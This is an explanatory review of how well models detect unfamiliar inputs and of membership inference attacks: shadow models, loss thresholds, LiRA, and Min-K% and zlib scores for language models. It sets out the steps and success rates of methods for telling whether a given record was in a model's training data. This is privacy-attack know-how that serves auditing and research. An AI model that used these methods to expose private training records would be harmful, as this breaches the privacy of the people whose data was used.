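On a more realistic mix of six image sets, the extra class also reduced the share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network accepted from 51% to 6%. The squares probably contributed little to this, because Rashid and colleagues had trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, and an ordinary extra class with the same training did equally well. Li and colleagues found that such a class helps mainly with inputs that resemble its own training examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.

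### Models that score the whole image

Unlike a classifier, a density model estimates how probable the input itself is under the training distribution, which seems like a direct measure of familiarity. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this measure with Glow, a model that converts images into simple random noise by reversible steps, so it can compute an exact density. The paper reported bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value of each pixel. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

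A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.39 bits for its training photographs and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for house numbers, which were not in its training data. Another, trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, needed 2.96 bits for new clothing pictures and 1.83 for handwritten digits. Compared with new CIFAR-10 photographs, the first model needed about 0.08 fewer bits for its training photographs and more than 1 bit fewer for house numbers, a difference about fourteen times as large.

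Nalisnick and colleagues found the same preference in two other types of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. It also appeared when they trained Glow on faces or on ImageNet, and averaging five models did not remove it. Images of a single solid colour scored best, at 0.59 bits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10. They concluded that comparing likelihoods alone "cannot identify the training set or inputs like it".

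Comparing two models on the same images gives the expected result, because the simplicity of the images affects both scores. In their figures, house numbers score 2.39 bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.06 under a model trained on house numbers, where fewer bits mean higher probability.

### Simplicity and likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the effect to variance. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so data packed tightly around the middle get a higher average density than the data the curve was fitted to. In line with this, making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

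Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation by adding very faint noise to the house-number images. Their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet their likelihood dropped below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so variance can't be the main cause.

Faint noise makes an image harder to compress, which fits the explanation by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, that simpler images get higher likelihoods. They took images of pure noise and averaged the pixels in ever larger blocks until each image was one solid colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen image sets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the compressed size of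 the image. An ordinary file compressor, which has no training data, would have ranked the images in almost the same order.

Serrà and colleagues therefore subtracted the compressor's bits from the model's:

S = bits needed by the model − bits needed by the compressor

A high S marks an input as unfamiliar. S has the same form as Morris and colleagues' measure of memorised bits, but with the sign reversed and a general-purpose compressor as the reference. Under Glow, the AUC for recognising house numbers as less familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100 photographs, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736 under Glow and barely changed under PixelCNN++ (0.526 to 0.535). The correction removes the absurd results but helps much less when the two collections contain similar photographs.

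Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attributed the problem to the assumption that familiar inputs should have the highest density. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence contains some tails. Their test therefore flags inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as unusually low. It caught several of the difficult cases, though Serrà and colleagues note that it needs batches of inputs of the same type.

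A model's ranking of images by likelihood can depend very little on its training data. Lu and colleagues trained models on a single CIFAR-10 photograph, the one to which earlier models had assigned the lowest likelihood, and then ranked the whole test set by likelihood. For iGPT, which predicts images piece by piece, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of a model trained on the full set. For Glow, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to simple images, although their only training image was complex. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13, and seemed to rank images by their resemblance to the training photograph. Lu and colleagues leave open what causes the general preference for simple images. The preference may also be specific to certain kinds of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge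 in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the effect is rare in tables.

Differences in complexity between images can hide which ones were in the training set (the "members"), even when members and non-members are equally complex on average. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, trained an image generator on half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and tried to distinguish that half from the other by how accurately the generator reconstructed each image. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified 3% of members. Simple images had low error and complex ones had high error, whether or not they were members. Dividing each error by the image's JPEG file size raised the share of members identified to 28%, and from 5% to 50% on another image set. These generators trained for a long time on small collections, which favours memorisation,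 so the rates may not transfer to large commercial models.

### Whether confidence measures unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty concerns the label, and their objection applies to confident answers as well as doubtful ones. A bird classifier has learned the features that separate robins from wrens and magpies, and a red ball on a lawn may have enough of those features to be classified as a robin. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the underlying idea the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

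Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers at confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Confidence did no better than chance at telling pictures of striped textures from familiar images. BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted over 95% of the pairs from a different collection built for the same task. A confident answer from this model therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

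Density models don't escape the objection. The odds that an image came from another source depend on the ratio

p(image | other source) / p(image | training source)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues showed that improving this estimate can even hurt. They fitted a density model to a network's features and then made its fit steadily worse, and its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

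Some poor results have a simpler cause. In one benchmark examined in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the "unfamiliar" images included a class on which the network had trained, and correcting this mistake raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats this as separate from the problem Li and colleagues describe, and other recent work supports their doubts about confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that when images were altered until people could no longer label them, detectors based on the network's output flagged none of them, while one based on distances between internal features flagged them all. Training methods also matter. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 networks with the same architecture but different training recipes and finds that a network's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well its scores reveal unfamiliar inputs.

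### From averages to single inputs

Networks are still usually more confident on inputs that resemble their training data. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was clearly more confident on average on CIFAR-10 photographs than on house numbers, and confidence separated the two with an AUC of 0.85. Yet a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers, so the likelihood ratio of an answer above this threshold was only about 1.2. If an image was equally likely to come from either source, such an answer raised the probability of CIFAR-10 from 50% to 55%.

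An unconfident answer was more informative, because house numbers fell below the threshold more than four times as often as CIFAR-10 photographs (22% against 5%). But when an input could have come from more than two sources, low confidence gives little indication of which one it came from. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that detection scores separate CIFAR-10 from many kinds of altered or unrelated images, but that the scores for those kinds overlap heavily.

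Claims about training data are often about one photograph or one article, so an average gap is of limited use. Pooling many inputs helps if their errors are scattered in both directions, but not if they share a bias. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers as a group than to its training images, so a larger sample of them would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

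## Inferring whether one record was used

To judge whether a photograph was in the training set, an investigator needs to know how confident the network would have been about it without training on it. Membership inference methods have improved mostly by estimating this better. Researchers call these methods attacks because most come from privacy research.

### Imitating the model

Shokri and colleagues start by training shadow models, which imitate the model under investigation (the target). The investigator can't see the target's training data but knows exactly which records each shadow model was trained on. The shadow models use the same training algorithm as the target and the same kind of records, but none that the target trained on. If a commercial service trained the target, the investigator can use the same service to train the shadow models.

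The investigator then runs each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records, labelling the outputs "in" and "out". The investigator uses these outputs to train a second network, the attack classifier, to classify a record as "in" or "out" from its true label and the full list of class probabilities. Each class has a separate attack classifier because the usual pattern of probabilities differs from class to class. Finally, the investigator gives the target's probabilities for the disputed record to the attack classifier for that record's class.

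One of the targets was a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. When the attack used 20 shadow models trained on real shopping records, 93.5% of the records it flagged were members. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would have given 50%. Shokri and colleagues also tried the attack without real records. They started from random records and kept changing them until the target classified them with high confidence, expecting such records to resemble its training data. Of the records this version flagged, 89.6% were members, but it found only 53% of the members, compared with 99% when the attack used real records. It did badly on classes with few training examples, for which the search rarely found realistic records.

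### One threshold for every record

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) got results similar to those of the shadow-model attack with a single query and no shadow models. They classified a record as a member if its loss was below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the images they flagged were members, compared with 72–74% for the shadow-model attack. On CIFAR-100, 87% were members, compared with more than 99% for the shadow-model attack. Both attacks found nearly all the members.

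An even cruder rule is to label every correctly classified record a member. Its true positive rate is the model's accuracy on training data, and its false positive rate is the accuracy on new data. Its advantage over guessing is the difference between these rates, which is the generalisation gap. For a model with 100% training accuracy and 67% test accuracy, the advantage is 33 percentage points. Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version for any loss with a maximum value B. If the rule labels a record "non-member" with probability equal to its loss divided by B, the advantage is the gap in average loss between new and training data, divided by B.

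The crude rule is a useful baseline because an attack that can't beat it gains nothing from information beyond whether the model was right. The table compares the rule with the shadow-model attack on several of the Google-trained models. The baseline figures follow from the two accuracies, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correct flags, baseline | Correct flags, shadow models |
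|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Hospital procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Places visited | 100% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 60.3% | 93.5% |

For the first three models, the shadow models add almost nothing. The last two models have nearly the same accuracies, yet the attack does far better on one than on the other, so the gap can't fully explain the difference. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to retain more information about its training data.

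A small gap does not guarantee privacy either. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that uses a secret key to generate extra training examples from the real ones. The resulting network performs normally on new data, but anyone with the key can identify members almost perfectly. No honest developer would train a model this way, but the procedure proves that members can be identified even when a model does not overfit.

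### Easy records and hard records

A single threshold does much worse when false positives matter. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The network classified 92% of new images correctly. A loss threshold identified membership correctly 60% of the time, but no threshold beat chance at false positive rates below 20%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing, so very low loss was no evidence that an image had been in the training set. High loss was good evidence that an image was absent, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

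Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. Some images had very low loss even in networks that had not trained on them, while others had fairly high loss even in networks that had. An easy image that was not used in training can therefore look more like training data than a hard image that was, and a network that is overconfident in general produces more of these false positives.

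Later attacks correct for the difficulty of each record. In the simplest version, by Lauren Watson and colleagues (2021), the investigator trains reference models without the disputed record and subtracts their average loss on it from the target's loss. This removes what a model could predict without training on the record, as does the measure of memorised bits that Morris and colleagues use for text. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 1.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss threshold caught none.

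### The likelihood-ratio attack

Subtracting an average ignores how much the score varies from one model to another. An increase of one unit means a lot if models trained without the record nearly always agree, and very little if they differ by two or three. Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), takes this into account. It has four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half with the disputed record and half without it.
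2. Convert each model's confidence p in the record's true label into the score log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target's score and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

The conversion in the second step spreads out the values near 0 and 1, where raw confidences bunch up. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve, which neither the confidence nor the loss does. If both curves have the same spread σ, and μ_in and μ_out are the mean scores with and without the record, the ratio for a score s is

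ratio = exp( [(s − μ_out)² − (s − μ_in)²] / 2σ² )

Suppose the bird classifier gives a very clear photograph of a robin a confidence of 0.99, which is a score of 4.6. Reference models average 4.4 without the photograph in their training data and 6.0 with it, with a spread of 0.5. The classifier's score is close to the first average and well below the second. The ratio is about 0.02, so the score is roughly 50 times as likely if the photograph was absent.

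A second photograph shows a wren half hidden in a hedge. The classifier gives it a confidence of 0.60, for a score of 0.4. Reference models trained without this photograph have an average score of −2.0, a confidence of about 0.12. Those trained with it average 0.5, and the spread is 1 in both cases. The observed score is therefore about 18 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set. If each photograph started with a 10% chance of being in the training set, the wren's chance rises to 67% and the robin's falls to 0.2%. A loss threshold would instead rank the robin as more likely to be in the training set than the wren.

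The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no test with the same false positive rate catches more members than one based on the ratio of the two probabilities. The lemma requires the probability of the entire trained model under each hypothesis, which nobody can compute. LiRA instead uses a single score and assumes that it follows a bell curve, so it only approximates the best test.

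Carlini and colleagues compared the methods using 256 reference models, on networks that generalised fairly well:

| Attack | Correct answers, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Difficulty correction (Watson and colleagues) | 59.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
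| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The first three attacks are almost equal in overall accuracy but very different at the strict threshold. At that threshold, LiRA misses more than nine in ten members on CIFAR-10, but a flag has a likelihood ratio of 84, enough to raise a 10% chance of membership to about 90%. Part of LiRA's gain came from also querying the target model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, like those developers often add to training data. Without these copies, it caught 5.6% of members.

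*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, among attacks that use only a model's outputs, LiRA is still widely regarded as the best at very low false positive rates. It also finds that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. This is only a tendency, as Carlini and colleagues found that some networks were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

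LiRA works best on unusual records. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 atypical images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training data and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each image. The curves overlapped heavily for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images, were further apart for images from another source, and were furthest apart for images with random wrong labels. A network would not be confident in a random wrong label unless it had trained on that very example, so familiarity with similar images cannot explain a high score.

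### What the investigator has to know

The reference models must behave as the target would have. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a similar architecture worked nearly as well as the same one, and overlap between the reference data and the target's data made no difference. The most damaging mistake was guessing wrong about which altered copies of images the developer had used in training. Reference data from a different source also reduced the number of members identified at low false positive rates.

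A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record, so the investigator can train them before knowing which record is in dispute. It estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident on the record as the target model is. The estimate is 35% for the clear robin and 0.8% for the hidden wren. This version identified 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

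Both versions rely on the bell curve at strict thresholds. An investigator with 128 models trained without a record cannot observe the score that only one such model in 1,000 would exceed, and has to extrapolate it from the curve. Carlini and colleagues checked the extrapolation by measuring the false positive rate over thousands of non-members. That rate is an average, and the rate for a particular kind of record can be very different.

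### Non-members that resemble a member

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, measured the false positive rate on non-members that closely resemble a member. For example, if a volunteer takes two pictures of the same robin and uploads only one to the training set, the other picture is such a non-member.

They present the problem as a trial. An auditor suspects a company of training on private records and gives the judge a list of records that an attack has flagged, along with evidence that the attack rarely flags non-members. The auditor has every advantage, including access to the model's internals and data from the same distribution as the company's. The judge shows the list to the company, which knows nothing about the attack. The company then collects records that resemble those on the list but were certainly not in its training data, for example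 because they appeared only after training ended. If the attack flags these much more often than the auditor's evidence implied, the judge dismisses the case.

To test whether the company's defence would work, Rezaei and Liu trained networks on five image datasets and ran five attacks: the four in the table above and an earlier one of their own. They treated two images as similar if the target network produced nearly the same features for both just before its final layer. They obtained similar non-members in three ways:

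- They searched a large public collection for the images with the closest features and the same label.
- They gave a generator slightly altered features of a member, from which it produced a new image.
- They took a non-member with the same label and changed its pixels slightly until its features matched the member's.

The search needed a large collection with matching classes, which the researchers had only for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The next table shows the search results for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with each attack at the strictest threshold it allowed. The last column is the product of the two before it.

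| Attack | False positive rate, ordinary non-members | Increase for similar non-members | Resulting rate, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 17.5% | 4.3 times | 75% |
| Shadow models | 0.049% | 363 times | 18% |
| Difficulty correction | 0.029% | 117 times | 3.4% |
| Rezaei and Liu's attack | 0.009% | 365 times | 3.3% |
| LiRA | 0.011% | 103 times | 1.1% |

The increases are large partly because the original rates are tiny, and LiRA still left about 99% of the similar images unflagged. But at about the same threshold it flagged only 0.57% of actual members, half the rate for similar non-members. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LiRA, because Rezaei and Liu chose images similar to the members with the highest scores, so it doesn't prove that LiRA can't tell a member from its neighbour. Still, the auditor's figure of 0.011% would be 100 times too low for the records most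 likely to be confused with the disputed one.

Images with altered pixels were often more effective. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, LiRA flagged about 16% of members and 0.03% of ordinary non-members, a likelihood ratio above 500. It flagged about 11% of the altered non-members, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. At this strength the alterations were visible, so these images are less natural neighbours than the ones from the search. The effect of the generated images varied widely, raising LiRA's false positive rate by a factor of 3,668 for one CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for another. Rezaei and Liu's own attack resisted them in several cases, but only because it could distinguish generated images from real ones.

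The images' resemblance to members caused the increase, not the fact that they came from a new source. When Rezaei and Liu used the whole public collection instead of just the closest images, the false positive rate fell slightly, as one would expect if networks are less confident on unfamiliar data.

Rezaei and Liu had less success showing that closer resemblance produces a closer score. The relationship was clear for generated images but not for images found by the search, where many members shared the same nearest neighbour. They call the search result inconclusive and suggest repeating the test with a larger collection. Their networks were also heavily overfitted. The one trained on CIFAR-100 classified every training image correctly but only 33% of new ones, so the size of the effect may differ in models that overfit less.

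Correcting for difficulty doesn't solve the problem, because the correction depends on what else is in the reference models' training data. Suppose the hidden wren is the picture the volunteer kept, and the developer trained on another picture of the same bird taken a second later. The reference models averaged −2.0 without the disputed picture, but few of them had trained on the second one. If all of them had trained on it, they might average 0.0 without the disputed picture and 0.8 with it. The target's score of 0.4 would then give a ratio of about 1 instead of 18. An investigator who doesn't know about the second picture has no reason to include it in the reference models' training data.

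Rezaei and Liu conclude that current attacks identify "memorized subpopulations" more reliably than individual records. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' experiment on syndicated news, in which near-copies in the training data caused almost every absent article to be flagged as present. This limitation matters less when the claim is about a group of records. If someone complains that a face-recognition company trained on their photographs, for example, it may not matter which ones.

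For claims about a single record, Rezaei and Liu want the error rate measured on similar records. Forensic scientists do something similar when they calculate the probability of a chance DNA match using how common the genetic variants are in the relevant population. Rezaei and Liu would treat a record flagged by an attack as a lead for further investigation, or the flag as evidence once something else has ruled out the similar records.

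### Whether different attacks agree

An investigator might try to confirm a flag by running a second attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, tested how often this would work. They ran seven attacks, including the four from the first comparison above, on several datasets and types of network. They repeated each attack six times with different random choices, such as how to divide the data among the shadow models. For most comparisons, they set each run's false positive rate to 10%.

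Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of members that both caught by the number that at least one caught. If two runs each catch 100 members and have 57 in common, the overlap is 57/143, or about 0.4. Two runs of the same attack had an average overlap below 0.4, except for the loss threshold, which involves no random choices and so catches the same members every time. The overlap between two different attacks was also generally below 0.4 when they compared the members each attack caught in at least one run, and generally below 0.1 when they compared the members each caught in every run.

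Agreement was even lower at stricter thresholds. For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members were caught in every run at a false positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 10 at 0.1%. The random seed can therefore determine whether an attack flags a record.

Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned that a privacy audit with one attack will miss vulnerable records. By combining six runs of each of four attacks, they raised the share of CIFAR-10 members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 1.0% for the best single run to 5.6%. But because runs flag different records, an investigator making an accusation faces the opposite risk of flagging a record that wasn't used. If the investigator runs an attack six times at a false positive rate of 1% and reports a record flagged in any run, the overall false positive rate may be up to 6%. Requiring a flag in every run is safer. For LiRA and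 two of the other attacks, more than 95% of the records flagged in every run were members, even though each run had a false positive rate of 10%.

Agreement between different attacks is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* that many attacks rely on the model's confidence in the true label, so several of them can misclassify the same non-member when that confidence is unusually high.

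## Scoring a passage with a language model

LiRA needs many reference models trained the same way as the target, and few investigators can afford to train even one large language model. Most tests for language models therefore compute a single score for a passage from the target model's token probabilities, often with a correction for how predictable the passage is. These scores take little compute, but they are usually barely better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same source.

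### Token probabilities and perplexity

Several of these scores build on perplexity, the exponential of a passage's average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, with an average of 1.21, so the perplexity is about 3.4:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ) = e^1.21 ≈ 3.4

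N is the number of tokens and x_i is the i-th token. Perplexity and average loss rank passages in the same order, so a test can use either. Neither shows how the loss is spread over the passage. Here, the last token accounts for 43% of the total loss.

### Corrections for predictable text

The simplest test flags a passage if its loss is below a threshold, as in Yeom and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. Wu and Cao (2025) warn in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, that this produces many false positives, because a good language model also predicts unseen text well. For example, a standard copyright notice has a low loss whether or not the page it came from was in the training data. The other common scores are meant to remove this effect.

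The correction that takes the least computation divides the passage's loss by its size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Suppose one passage has a loss of 1.0 and compresses to 200 bytes, while another of the same length has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 500 bytes. The first looks more like training data by loss alone, but the second does after the correction because its ratio is lower (0.004 against 0.005). Serrà and colleagues make a similar correction for images, but they subtract instead of dividing. The zlib correction is limited because zlib detects repeated strings but contains no information about language or facts. Any language model can predict the last word of "the capital of France is Paris", but zlib can barely shorten the sentence.

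The reference score uses a second language model to correct for the passage's difficulty. The method is the same as for images, except that it usually subtracts the loss of one ready-made reference model instead of the average loss of many purpose-built ones. Ideally, the reference model has trained on similar text but not on the passage itself. If both models trained on the passage, both losses fall and the subtraction removes the evidence. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that training sets overlap because developers tend to collect whatever the web offers. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly, and they describe the choice as largely a matter of trial and error. The two models may also split text into different tokens, which makes their losses hard to compare.

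Another approach compares the passage with slightly altered copies. The investigator replaces a few words with plausible alternatives, measures the model's loss on each version, and subtracts the copies' average loss from the original's. If the original has a loss of 2.0 and the copies average 2.6, the score is −0.6. A model that has memorised the exact wording should have a much lower loss on the original than on the copies. But the substitutes are often slightly odd, so the copies may have a higher loss even if the model never trained on the original.

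Duan and colleagues measured this effect by replacing 5% of the tokens in member passages with tokens of similar meaning. A loss threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members flagged only about 2.5% of these altered members. The altered passages therefore looked less like training data than passages the model had never trained on. Wu and Cao add that it is hard to alter every passage to the same degree.

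*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which scores a passage using only its least likely tokens. The idea is that an unseen passage usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probability, while a passage from the training data contains fewer. The investigator picks a percentage k in advance and averages the log probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens. With k at 50, the four-token example keeps only 0.25 and 0.125, for an average log probability of −1.73. An average closer to zero suggests that the passage was in the training data. But some unseen passages also contain no unlikely words. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text made up of common words as training data.

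Its successor, Min-K%++, adjusts for how predictable each position was. The score for a token is

z = (log p(token) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities at that position. The investigator then averages the lowest k% of these values. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.125. If the model gave the other 0.875 to a single alternative, z is −2.6. If the model spread the 0.875 evenly over 35 alternatives, the actual token was its first choice and z is +2.6. Min-K% treats the two cases alike. (*Gap-K%* (2026) proposes a related score based on the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.) Wu and Cao object that familiar words do not make a familiar passage, so even a high score need not mean that the passage was in the training data.

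### Near-chance results on a random split

Duan and colleagues ran the first broad test of these scores on randomly split data. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data was the Pile, a public text collection with a separate test portion. For each of seven sources, they took 1,000 members from the training portion and 1,000 non-members from the test portion, and cut each passage to at most 200 words. They also removed test documents that nearly duplicated training documents. The table gives AUCs for the largest model, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

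| Source | Loss | zlib | Reference model | Altered copies | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.497 | 0.512 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.519 | 0.530 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.683 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.558 | 0.511 | 0.521 |

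Outside GitHub, no score reached an AUC above 0.6 at any model size. The reference score was usually the best, and larger models were slightly easier to attack. Studies that reported AUCs above 0.7 had mostly compared older members with newer non-members, so their scores may have reflected the age of the text.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that developers train on huge collections and use most passages about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. To test the effect of data volume, they attacked saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, always using members from the most recent 100 steps so that forgetting would not affect the comparison. The AUC typically rose during the first few thousand steps, then gradually fell as the models trained on more data. To test the effect of repetition, they used another project's models, trained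 for 1 to 14 passes over their text. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

The second explanation is that members and non-members share much of their wording. Duan and colleagues measured what share of each non-member's seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. The average was about a third for Wikipedia, 41% for PubMed Central and 77% for GitHub. When they kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central.

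Non-members selected for unusual wording are less like the training data in general, so a model would predict them less well even if it had memorised nothing. The higher AUCs therefore do not mean that the loss had become better at detecting membership. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter moves the test closer to distribution inference. Overlap also can't explain the differences between sources, because GitHub had both the highest overlap and the highest AUCs.

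### Running the strongest attack on language models

The near-chance results could mean that the scores were too weak or that the models contained little evidence of membership. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this by running LiRA on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples from C4, a large collection of web text. Each attack scored passages by their loss and used 128 reference models. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

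In the main experiment, each model trained once on each passage, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. LiRA clearly beat guessing at some sizes, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC was 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training set at about 8.3 million passages for every model, the larger models were consistently easier to attack. The irregular pattern therefore seems to depend on how the amount of data grows with the model.

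An outside investigator would have much less to work with than Hayes and colleagues, who knew the target model's architecture and training method and drew their reference models' data from the same pool as the target's. They regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker scores could achieve in the same setting. The limit may be different for much larger models, but crude scores are evidently not the only reason for near-chance results.

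Repeating the training data made the attack more successful, as Duan and colleagues had found. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the training set. When the researchers trained the model for two passes over half as much text, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC was 0.744. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With single-pass training, the AUC for a model of this size peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training passages and was below 0.7 with far fewer or far more.

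A test with an AUC near 0.7 can still be unreliable on the passages it flags most confidently. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 passages with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model were members. Since half of the original pool were members, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would raise a 10% chance of membership to about 22%. Evidence this weak is more useful when an investigator can pool it over many passages.

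The result for a given passage also varied between training runs. For many members, LiRA's chance of identifying them was close to 50%, and changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result. Passages that the model had trained on recently were easier to identify, and longer passages often were too.

A correct flag did not mean that the model could reproduce the passage. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 passages and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the member easiest to reproduce, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the exact continuation. In a copyright dispute, evidence that a developer used a text is therefore separate from evidence that the model can output it.

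### Recent models and matched passages

In *OLMo-Detect*, the most recent controlled test, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using text from three stages of training. They matched members and non-members by wording, and by date and quality where they could. To check the match, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups using only the words in each passage. Its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for every source, so differences in vocabulary could not have helped the methods much.

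Zlib, one of the oldest scoring methods, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% got 0.66 and plain perplexity 0.65. Min-K%++ got only 0.56, and Shi and colleagues suggest that its adjustment removes some of the evidence of membership along with the predictability. The best classifier trained on labelled members and non-members did no better than zlib, at 0.68, and fell to 0.61 on sources absent from its training.

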